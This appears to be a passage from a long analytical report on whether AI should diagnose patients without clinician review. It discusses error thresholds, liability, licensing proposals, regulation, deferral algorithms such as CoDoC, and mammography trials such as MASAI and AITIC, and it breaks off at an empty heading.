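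Two doctors can agree that a patient has a 5% chance of a disease and still disagree about whether to treat it. A doctor who considers a missed case 50 times as bad as a false alarm will treat, while one who considers it 10 times as bad will not.

Research can supply part of the ratio. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 5% chance of a blood clot in the lungs, so about 50 have one. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that treatment saves the lives of 10 of every 100 patients with a clot and causes serious bleeding in 2 of every 100 people treated. Treating all 1,000 would prevent 5 deaths and cause 20 serious bleeds, so it is right if a death is worse than four serious bleeds. Most people would probably agree that it is if a serious bleed means a week in hospital, but some would disagree if it means a stroke that leaves them unable to speak. A larger trial would give more precise estimates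 of the deaths prevented and bleeds caused, but it could not show how many bleeds are as bad as one death.

For the same reason, accuracy data alone cannot always show which of two systems is better. In this invented example, both systems assess the same 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| Correct answers | 815 | 935 |
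| Missed cases | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 180 | 45 |

System B is right far more often, but System A misses 15 fewer cases and raises 135 more false alarms. System A is therefore better whenever a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad, System A's mistakes are as bad as 430 false alarms and System B's are as bad as 1,045. This is a difficulty for the view that AI should lead wherever it is more accurate, because a system can gain accuracy by making fewer harmless mistakes and more dangerous ones.

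Careful researchers leave open how many false alarms one miss should count for. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* describes a model that helps decide which heart patients should skip a CT scan and go straight to angiography with a catheter. The paper reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at several thresholds between 5% and 30%, and the reader has to choose among them. At 5%, one miss counts as much as 19 false alarms, and at 30% it counts as much as 2.3.

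### Who should set the threshold

People therefore have to decide how bad a missed diagnosis is, but this does not require a clinician to review every case. The statin guidance in England and Wales applied one such judgement to millions of patients, and a computer can compare a patient's risk with a fixed figure. A hospital could choose a threshold for a diagnostic system, publish it and let the software apply it. This might even be an improvement, since physicians rarely state their thresholds and two of them can treat the same patient differently without noticing that they disagree about values.

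Defenders of the view can answer that patients differ too. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the ACP argues that AI cannot appreciate a patient's values over time or form a therapeutic alliance with the patient. A fixed threshold would be wrong for someone who fears a disabling stroke more than death, but software can ask patients what they fear, and physicians also have to ask. A physician may be better at explaining what life after a stroke is like, or at noticing that the patient has misunderstood the question. Those are good reasons for a physician to talk with the patient when the patient's answer could change the decision.

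In many cases, a patient's values would not change the decision. Suppose that nearly all patients would consider a missed disease as bad as 10 to 50 false alarms. Their values would affect the decision only if the probability of disease were between about 2% and 9%. At 40% they would all choose treatment, and at 0.1% they would all decline it. A hospital could reserve conversations about values for patients in the middle range, provided that the AI system's probabilities are right. If the system reports 1% when the true figure is 6%, the patient would miss a conversation that could have changed the decision.

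Whoever sets a threshold in advance may have other interests. Daneshvar and colleagues warn about AI output that leaves out a suitable option because of its cost. Wachter describes the opposite incentive in his Tradeoffs interview. A hospital might earn more when its physicians prescribe a $20,000 drug, and its software might push them towards it even though a $2,000 drug works just as well. A physician who reviews one case at a time may not notice, because each recommendation can look reasonable on its own. Publishing the thresholds and letting outsiders audit the pattern of decisions would protect patients better.

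### Who answers for a mistake

A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis may want an explanation, compensation and some assurance that the same mistake will not harm others. A physician can explain the decision, usually has malpractice insurance to pay for the harm, and can lose the licence to practise. Software cannot lose a licence or pay compensation itself. The ACP's 2026 paper also gives AI's inability to be accountable to patients as a reason to protect the patient's relationship with a physician.

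Under American malpractice law, a physician is generally liable when a patient is harmed by care that falls below what a reasonably careful physician would have provided. Neither following an AI system nor overriding it automatically protects the physician. A patient harmed because the physician followed an incorrect AI diagnosis or overrode a correct one can argue that a careful physician would have acted differently.

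*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians as accountable in both situations, although they can rarely see how the system reached its answer. Vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service, and hospitals point to the vendors' certifications. The article is a practical guide for clinicians and does not analyse court decisions, so it is better evidence of how clinicians see their position than of how judges would rule.

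Michelle Mello, a scholar of health law at Stanford, has questioned whether it is fair to hold physicians liable for an AI system's errors. In a conversation that Wachter recounted to Health Populi, she imagined a physician who trusts a system because it was right the last 20 times, and whose patient sues when it is wrong. If physicians seldom catch such errors, requiring their signature gives the patient someone to sue without making the diagnosis safer. Abdelqader and colleagues' highest risk category includes both autonomous diagnosis and arrangements that shift liability to clinicians without giving them meaningful control.

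Some of the responsibility may move to hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. Courts may consult it when they decide what reasonable care requires. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a physician could cite the guidance to argue that the responsibility lies with the health care organisation, and so reduce or avoid personal liability.

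If no clinician took part in a diagnosis, the patient could in principle sue the hospital that deployed the system or the company that made it, but American law on such cases is largely unsettled. Wachter told Tradeoffs that "we don't know who to sue if a doctor doesn't sign the note". Emanuel, on the other side of the debate, also told Southwick in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) that regulation, liability and payment all have to be resolved before autonomous AI can spread widely, and that none of them is ready.

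This is a good reason to wait for clearer law, but it does not show that a physician must review every case. Legislators could make the developer or the hospital liable for every harmful error an autonomous system makes, even if no one was careless. Patients would then know whom to sue, and the companies best placed to fix the software would have a financial reason to do so. The ACP already wants developers to be accountable for how their models perform.

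### Licensing an AI system

In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (*JAMA*, late April 2026), Alon Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel instead propose licensing autonomous clinical AI much as states license physicians. Wachter and Emanuel agree on this even though they disagree about whether physicians improve on AI.

Bergman explained the details to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination and any relevant specialty examinations. It would then work under supervision in the clinic, rather like a newly qualified doctor, while clinicians reviewed its handling of a set number of patients.

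The system would receive a licence only after that, which would cover defined tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician. It would hand over any case that fell outside its permitted tasks or looked serious. The licence would last one or two years, with continuous monitoring. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would run the certification, paid for by fees from developers. The clinic would have to test the system on its own patients, report harmful events and arrange for difficult cases to reach a human.

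The proposal answers part of the accountability argument. A regulator could suspend or narrow the licence after a serious error, and the clinic would be responsible for how it used the system. But a licence showing that a system was fit to practise does not necessarily settle who pays compensation when it harms someone. Bressman, Shachar and Stern had already raised the idea of licensing AI in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye replied in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where they called the idea "a clever thought experiment" but saw liability as an unresolved problem.

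The examinations are probably the weakest part. An examination question contains the facts needed to answer it, so a high score is weak evidence of how a system performs when a decisive fact is missing. The supervised period is a better test, but it has to be long. If reviewers find no serious error in 300 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a system that saw 50,000 patients a year would make about 500 serious errors.

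A single update can change an AI system's abilities, whereas a physician's rarely shift overnight. Renewing the licence once a year would come too late to catch a faulty update, so catching one in time depends largely on the continuous monitoring and on whether a substantially changed model has to qualify again.

### What the law requires at present

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

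Article 14 does not require a clinician to confirm every diagnosis, though it does have a confirmation rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Under that rule, at least two people must generally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including emergency triage of patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

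The United States has no comparable federal statute, and states are setting different rules of their own. Penn LDI counts more than 250 state bills that affect AI in health care. California bars insurers from using AI to deny coverage, which protects human judgement in payment decisions but not in diagnosis. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human approval. Axios reports that the Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper in August 2026 that considers assessing generative AI medical devices in a similar way to how physicians are assessed.

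Two advocacy groups have drafted bills for states to copy. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would make autonomous clinical AI a new class of health care provider with its own state licence. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) distinguishes systems that provide information from systems that act alone, and preventive care from care for critical conditions. It also declares that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human practitioners, a provision plainly aimed at groups such as the AMA.

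Utah has gone furthest, with a new state law that allows AI to prescribe some drugs and a state-run pilot programme for prescription renewals. A Penn LDI commentary describes renewing a stable, long-term prescription as less risky than diagnosing a disease, so good results in Utah would be weak evidence for autonomous diagnosis. But even renewals involve some diagnostic judgement. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, who spoke for the American Academy of Family Physicians at the AMA meeting, objected that refills of drugs for diabetes, depression or blood clots are not "merely administrative transactions". A patient on a blood thinner who has started to fall at home may need a new assessment before the next refill, and the falls may not be in the prescription record.

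## The view that tasks and cases should be divided

Utah's pilot programme gives AI one limited task, renewing prescriptions. Some researchers want hospitals to divide diagnostic work in a similar way. In July 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol published an editorial in the journal *Radiology* called *Beyond Assistance*. They argue for role separation, which means giving AI and radiologists different tasks or different cases instead of having both judge the same one. Rajpurkar, like two of the *JAMA* essay's authors, has a commercial interest in medical AI. He co-founded a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor' between AI, radiologists*.

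Rajpurkar and Topol begin with the disappointing results of assistive AI. A radiologist who sees the AI system's answer while reading a scan may trust it too much (automation bias) or too little (automation neglect), and often can't tell which mistake they are making. Emanuel and his co-authors conclude from similar evidence that the physician should step aside. Rajpurkar and Topol conclude only that the physician and the AI system should stop working on the same question. An experiment with radiologists also supports delegating whole cases to either the radiologist or the AI system. In the Radiological Society of North America article *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar says that current evidence supports neither full integration nor complete automation.

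### Three ways to divide a radiologist's work

In the editorial's AI-first model, AI does the first part of the work and a radiologist does the rest. RSNA gives the example of a trauma centre that has AI review chest X-rays overnight. AI could also collect the patient's history from the electronic record before the radiologist opens the scan. For the man with the shadow in his lung, the radiologist would then see the forty years of smoking and the weight loss, if someone had recorded them.

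In the clinician-first model, the radiologist interprets the scan, and AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. For example, a radiologist might find a small nodule on a chest CT scan, and AI would propose a date for the next scan. Rajpurkar suggests that the trauma centre could switch to this model when it teaches residents, who presumably need practice at reading scans without help.

The third model, case allocation, divides cases instead of tasks. AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest. For example, a screening system might clear the X-rays that look normal and pass only the abnormal ones to a radiologist.

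These models give AI very different shares of the diagnosis. Under the clinician-first model, the radiologist makes the whole diagnosis and AI mostly does paperwork. Under the AI-first model, the radiologist still reaches the conclusion, but it depends on what AI has prepared. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical physician who relies on an AI summary of a breathless patient's history. The summary reads well but omits a recent change of medication. The change is in the record, so it is part of the system's recorded inputs (X), but the physician who reads only the summary never learns of it. AI preparation can therefore add to the context the clinician is missing (U) as well as reduce it.

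Of the three models, only case allocation lets AI finish a diagnosis without a clinician, and researchers have tested it most directly. The editorial is a proposal, in which Rajpurkar and Topol ask for pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and the consequences for patients. They expect hospitals to mix the three models.

### Which tasks to delegate

Pan and colleagues offer a more detailed scheme for dividing tasks. A hospital first breaks a piece of work into tasks, then places each in one of four tiers according to how much harm an error could do, how easily a clinician can check the output, how urgent the decision is and how much it depends on the patient's circumstances.

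| Tier | What AI may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Supply information or options, while a physician decides | Final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing, withholding urgent care |
| 1 | Draft or summarise, for a clinician to check | Summary of earlier laboratory results and scans |
| 2 | Propose an analysis that a physician must accept, change or reject | Preliminary differential diagnosis, warning about a drug interaction |
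| 3 | Act within preset rules, with audits afterwards | Follow-up scheduling, triage of stable outpatient referrals |

A task moves to a stricter tier when the patient is unstable, the data are incomplete, the case is outside the system's validated range, or an error would be hard to reverse. Pan and colleagues also want stricter treatment for recommendations that affect vulnerable or underserved patients. These are sensible reasons for caution, but someone has to recognize when they apply, and software cannot do that if the relevant fact is missing from the record.

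Pan and colleagues based the scheme on a reading of the literature and present no data on whether it makes patients safer. They place every final diagnosis in tier 0, which is close to the American Medical Association's position. It is less clear which tier would apply to a system that clears normal X-rays. This could count as low-risk triage (tier 3), because almost all of the patients are healthy. It could also count as a final diagnosis of "no disease" (tier 0), and errors would be hard to detect because a missed cancer may cause no symptoms for a year or two. The scheme does not show how to weigh a low probability of error against the difficulty of detecting one. To make such decisions, a hospital needs to know how often AI and clinicians are wrong.

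### Deferral as an algorithm

Deferral means that an AI system hands a case to a clinician under a rule set beforehand. Researchers can use a computer to work out the rule from past cases. For each case, they collect the AI system's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct answer according to the reference standard. They group the cases into bands by AI score, count how often the AI system and the clinicians were wrong in each band, and assign the band to whichever was wrong less often. The AI system or a clinician then decides each new case, depending on which band its score falls in.

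The following example, with invented numbers, covers 10,000 cases.

| AI score | Cases | AI errors | Clinician errors | Who decides | Errors after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7,000 | 35 (0.5%) | 70 (1%) | AI | 35 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 240 (12%) | Clinician | 240 |
| High | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 80 (8%) | AI | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 495 | 390 | | 335 |

The clinicians are more accurate overall, yet giving 8,000 of the cases to the AI system cuts errors from 390 to 335. It also frees the clinicians from four-fifths of their work. In symbols, if band *b* contains *n* cases and the AI system and the clinicians have error rates *a* and *c* in it, then

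errors after division = Σ *n*_b × min(*a*_b, *c*_b)

On the cases used to set the rule, this sum is never larger than the number of errors either party would make alone. It is smaller than both only if each party does better in at least one band. If one party does better in every band, the rule gives it every case, which is what the *JAMA* essay recommends for AI.

The guarantee does not extend to other cases. Suppose a second hospital has a different scanner, and the AI error rate there is 1.5% in the low band and 10% in the high band, with everything else the same. If the hospital copies the rule, it will make 105 + 240 + 100 = 445 errors, which is 55 more than its clinicians would have made alone. If it measured the error rates again, it would find that its clinicians do better in every band. It would then give every case to them, make 390 errors, and gain nothing from the AI system. Because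 the low band is so large, even a rise from 0.5% to about 1.3% in that band would cancel the whole benefit if the other rates stayed the same.

Counting errors also doesn't distinguish missed diagnoses from false alarms. The AI system always answers "no disease" when the score is low, so its 35 errors in that band are all missed diagnoses. The clinicians' 70 errors might consist of 10 missed diagnoses and 60 false alarms. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the AI system's errors are as bad as 350 false alarms and the clinicians' are as bad as 160. The clinicians should then keep the low-band cases, although they make twice as many errors on them. A hospital therefore has to make a value judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm before it can draw up the rule.

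### CoDoC

Google researchers tested a version of this method called CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in July 2023. CoDoC is a small program added to an existing AI system. It learns only from the AI's scores, clinicians' opinions and the correct answers, without receiving any images, so a hospital can use it with commercial software that the hospital isn't allowed to modify.

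CoDoC estimates smooth curves showing how each party's accuracy changes with the score, whereas the invented example cuts the scores into fixed bands. Cancers are rare in screening, so a single band might contain only two or three, and one chance error could decide which party is assigned the band's cases. CoDoC also has a setting, which the example lacks, for the balance between missed disease and false alarms. The typical result in Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, is a rule that accepts the AI system's answer when the score is very low or very high and defers to a clinician in between.

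The researchers applied CoDoC to old screening records from three countries. The British test set contained mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers assess each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary. The first American test set had 7,074 breast examinations from New York University's hospital, each read by one radiologist. The Bangladeshi records came from 23,954 people who had attended tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka. Five commercial AI systems and a group of three radiologists had judged which chest X-rays were suspicious enough to justify a laboratory test. Half of these people formed the test set.

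| Sensitivity / specificity | Clinicians alone | AI alone | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| British mammograms, two readers | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| New York mammograms, one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Dhaka X-rays, third AI system | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |

In Britain the AI system was less accurate than two readers on both measures, but the combination did slightly better than the readers alone. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the reduction calculated from the specificities in the table is closer to a fifth. The bigger gain was in labour, since readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The New York result looks more dramatic, but only about 30 women in that test set had cancer, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by about three percentage points.

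CoDoC brought no significant gain for two of the five tuberculosis systems. To check whether a better deferral rule might have helped, the researchers allowed up to ten separate deferral zones and even tuned the rule on the test cases, which is normally avoided because it uses the answers to set the rule. There was still almost nothing to gain. These two systems were the most accurate of the five, and the cases in which a radiologist would have done better did not cluster at any particular score. The results for these two systems agree with the *JAMA* essay, at least on the narrow question of whether an X-ray justifies a tuberculosis test.

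CoDoC's other successes suggest that clinicians and AI often err on different patients. Among women over 70, for example, the British AI system raised more false alarms than the human reader. CoDoC deferred more of these women's scans, although it never received their ages. It recovered much of the lost accuracy but could not outperform the reader. The method works only to the extent that the AI system's confidence score indicates when the system is likely to be wrong, and confidence scores do not always do so.

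Dvijotham and colleagues also moved the British AI system to a second American site, where its accuracy dropped. The local radiologists had an advantage partly because they could see three-dimensional breast images that the AI system did not receive. The researchers then retuned the deferral rule on 8,783 local examinations, 139 of them with cancer. After that, CoDoC detected 6.9 percentage points more cancers than a single radiologist at a similar specificity (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.2), with fewer than half as many human readings. The method worked at the new site but needed new error rates, as in the invented example.

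These results come from a computer analysis of decisions that radiologists had already made. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical". The radiologists had read the usual mix of scans, most of them easy. Under a real deferral rule, they would see mainly doubtful scans and would know why they had received them. They might read these scans more carefully, or recall too many women. Either way, their old error rates would no longer apply.

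Google released the code and said it was working with outside partners to evaluate the method. Two prospective studies of breast screening, MASAI in Sweden and AITIC in Spain, have since reported results. Both used fixed cut-offs on the AI score, a simpler rule that did not depend on measuring the radiologists' errors in each score band.

### The MASAI trial

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the design of MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in the Swedish national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical.

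Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10. The manufacturer had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would fall at each score, but in this trial only 7.2% scored 10. The software failed to score 0.7% of examinations, and two radiologists read those as usual. At least one radiologist therefore read every scan, and the AI score determined only whether a second would read it too.

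The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported it in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published in the *Lancet* in January 2026. The interval cancer counts below come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

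| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false positives. These are large effects for a randomised trial of this size. The result for interval cancers is weaker than Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", implies. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse than standard reading. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met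 its target. But the confidence interval also includes an increase of 18%, or about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* therefore describes the 12% fall as nonsignificant.

The higher sensitivity comes mainly from the extra cancers found at screening (338 of 420 with AI, 262 of 355 without). Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared over the following two years. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may make treatment easier. Others might never have caused harm, so detecting them may have exposed women to treatment they did not need. Hernström and colleagues argue that this problem is not large, because most of the extra cancers were invasive and the number of low-grade cancers confined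 to the milk ducts did not rise. The next screening round should provide better evidence.

Radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31) than without it (40). These tumours can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a system can find more cancers overall and still do worse at finding one type.

The radiologists in MASAI also saw the AI output, so the trial did not test role separation alone. They could see the score from the start, and for scores of 8 and above they could turn on marks showing suspicious areas after completing their own reading. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. Knowing that cancer is rare among low-score scans should help a reader recall fewer healthy women, and knowing that it is common among high-score scans should make the reader look harder. Rajpurkar and Topol, by contrast,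 want to separate the roles partly because such influence can mislead. The trial's results do not separate the benefit of sending the right scans to two readers from the benefit of showing radiologists the scores and marks. They support using AI to allocate radiologists' time, but they do not show that AI and radiologists work better separately.

The Swedish radiologists also rejected many AI warnings. They were told to recall women in the top 1.2% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Their judgement prevented many false positives in this group. A hospital that let AI decide for high scores, as in the invented example, would have had very different results.

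### How far the Swedish result extends

The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that the randomised evidence for higher cancer detection with AI comes from one trial, in one country, with one AI system. Large non-randomised studies also found higher detection. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while radiologists' workload fell by a third. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, the rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Because these studies were not randomised, differences between the women, the radiologists or the years could explain part of the gains.

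The German study did not reduce the number of readers in the same way. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that two radiologists in that programme first read each scan independently, and a suspicion from either leads to a conference. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, added AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a scan with a high enough AI score went to the conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement is closer to role separation than MASAI was, because it keeps AI's opinion separate from the radiologists' at the start, but it adds a reader.

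The saving in MASAI came from removing the second of two readers. American practices normally have one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reader to remove. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports that Ambinder and colleagues found no clear benefit from AI assistance in that setting. Case allocation can still help such a clinic. ICT&health's *AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis* (2026) describes a Californian system that sends women with high AI scores to follow-up tests sooner. But a clinic with one reader per scan could save radiologists' reading time only by having no radiologist read some of the scans.

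### Scans without a human reader

Researchers had proposed this based on old records before they tried it prospectively. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes one such retrospective study, in which the 60% of mammograms with the lowest AI scores included no cancer that radiologists had found at screening. The researchers suggested that these scans might not need a radiologist.

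The AITIC study in Córdoba, Spain, tested the idea on women attending screening between 2022 and January 2024. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes its results for 31,301 women. The same version of Transpara as in MASAI classified the low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it also raised the share of women recalled for more tests from 4.8% to 5.5%.

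That is about seven more recalls for each additional cancer. In MASAI, the AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers, or about one more recall for each additional cancer. The rise in Spain occurred with ordinary mammograms. With three-dimensional images, detection and recalls stayed roughly the same, and the workload still fell by 65.5%.

According to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page by the manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, the AITIC researchers assessed each examination by both standard double reading and the AI strategy. Two radiologists therefore also read the scans that the AI strategy cleared. This protected the women while the study measured what would have happened without a human reader, and it allowed a direct comparison on the same scans.

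A Norwegian study gives a better idea of what such a strategy might miss. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 old examinations. Two radiologists had read each examination, finding 737 cancers in total. Both versions gave a low score (1 to 7) to about 68% of the examinations, close to the share that AI cleared in Spain.

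| Low-score examinations | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists had found | 32 | 10 |
| False alarms that radiologists had raised | 1,259 | 1,092 |
| False alarms per cancer | 39 | 109 |

If nobody had read the low-score scans, the programme would have missed 32 of the 737 cancers with the older version (1.7), or about one for every 2,500 unread scans. It would also have spared 1,259 healthy women a recall. Someone who considers a missed cancer 50 times as bad as a false alarm would have radiologists read these scans with version 1.7 but not with version 2.1, so a single software update can change the right division of labour. The calculation leaves out the radiologists' time, which favours leaving the scans unread. The harm from finding a cancer late also depends on how fast it grows.

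The same version also gives high scores more often in some places than in others. Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 7.2% of the examinations in MASAI and to 10.1% in Norway, where the women were aged 50 to 69 and the clinics used another manufacturer's X-ray machines. A Norwegian hospital that copied Sweden's cut-off would send a larger share of its scans to a second reader than the Swedish hospitals did. Larsen and colleagues' figures don't show how much of the difference is due to the machines and how much to the women's ages.

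AI seems better suited to clearing mammograms than to deciding on recalls. Even among the Norwegian scans with a score of 10, radiologists had found cancer in only about one in 19. In an American study reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), radiologists recalled 7.2% of women after ordinary mammograms, while AI alone would have recalled 14% at its stricter setting. The researchers judged that radiologists could probably trust the AI's low-risk results in a programme that screens women every year. A missed cancer would have longer to grow before the next scan in Norway, which screens women every two years, or in England, which screens them every three.

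An image score also leaves out what the woman reports. In MASAI's AI group, 169 of the 1,110 recalls were due to symptoms, such as a lump a woman had felt, rather than anything on the mammogram. Transpara received only the images, so it did not have this information. A programme in which no human reads low-score scans would need another way to act on symptoms, perhaps by asking about them at the appointment and sending any woman with a new lump straight to a clinician.

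The Spanish researchers do not think their results are enough to start such a programme. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, they ask for automatic checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the AI system's performance. Surveillance will be difficult, because once radiologists stop reading low-score scans, a missed cancer is found only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans. But at the older version's rate in Norway, a sample of 5,000 would contain about two cancers that radiologists could find. If the AI system became twice as likely to miss cancers, the sample would contain about four, and the hospital could easily mistake the difference for chance.

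## Whether clinicians hold decisive information that the data lack

A woman who mentions a new lump at her mammogram gives the clinic information that an AI system's score of the image does not include. The main argument for letting clinicians overrule a system that is more accurate on average is that they have information like this. The argument holds only if clinicians actually have it and use it well enough to make up for the errors they introduce.

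### The broken leg

The standard example comes from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula that uses a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. His family doctor knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula does not include. The doctor should ignore the formula, however good its record, because the probability that he will go, given the broken leg, is close to zero.

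Adding a variable for broken legs to the formula would not solve the problem. Professors rarely break a leg, so the data would contain too few cases to learn from, and the next exception might be something else, such as a sick child or a power cut.

Meehl nevertheless thought that formulas usually predict better than people do. By 1954 about 20 studies had compared the two, and the formula did at least as well in all of them. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the book's 1996 preface, in which Meehl reported that clinicians had done better in no more than 5% of 136 such studies from many fields. The philosophers Bishop and Trout point out that the review behind that figure included only studies in which the people had at least as much information as the formula, and they often had more.

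Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that the explanation is that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions to it. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost certainly keeps the professor at home. Most of the exceptions that clinicians find, such as an impression that a patient is not the type to relapse, are harder to verify and less certain to change the outcome.

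In an invented example, a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer for 80 of 100 patients, and a clinician knows of a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula lacks, in 3 of the other 20. Overriding only those 3 raises accuracy to 83%. If the clinician also overrides 10 others on a hunch, and the formula was right about 8 of them, accuracy falls to 77%. If a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no, overriding improves results only when the clinician is right in more than half of the disagreements. Dawes and his co-authors thought that clinicians who overrode formulas less often might outperform the formulas, but said that nobody had studied this properly.

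### Facts that clinicians do not ask about

Saul Weiner, a physician, and Alan Schwartz, a psychologist, study what they call contextual errors, in which a physician overlooks something in a patient's circumstances that is essential to planning the right care. For example, a man's asthma may have got worse because he lost his job and can no longer afford his inhaler. A physician who misses this may conclude that the disease has progressed and prescribe a stronger drug, which the patient can't afford either.

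In *Contextual Errors and Failures in Individualizing Patient Care* (2010), Weiner, Schwartz and their colleagues sent actors posing as patients, unannounced, to 111 American internists. Each actor dropped one hint about a possible medical complication and one about a possible problem in the patient's life. The physicians followed up 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the hints about the patient's life. When neither hint led to anything important, 73% of the physicians' treatment plans were free of errors. This fell to 38% when there was a medical complication and to 22% when there was a problem in the patient's life.

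These physicians often missed the decisive fact even though they had the patient in the room and had heard a hint. So U can be unknown to the clinician as well as to the software. The study graded treatment plans, so it is weaker evidence about diagnosis, although in the asthma example the physician is also wrong about why the patient is ill.

The result is a problem for the argument that clinicians should decide every case because they know the patient. A conversational system could ask every patient with worsening asthma whether they can still get their medicine, while a clinician might skip the question at the end of a busy day. The system might still miss something the patient would say aloud but not bother to type.

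### A test for information outside the data

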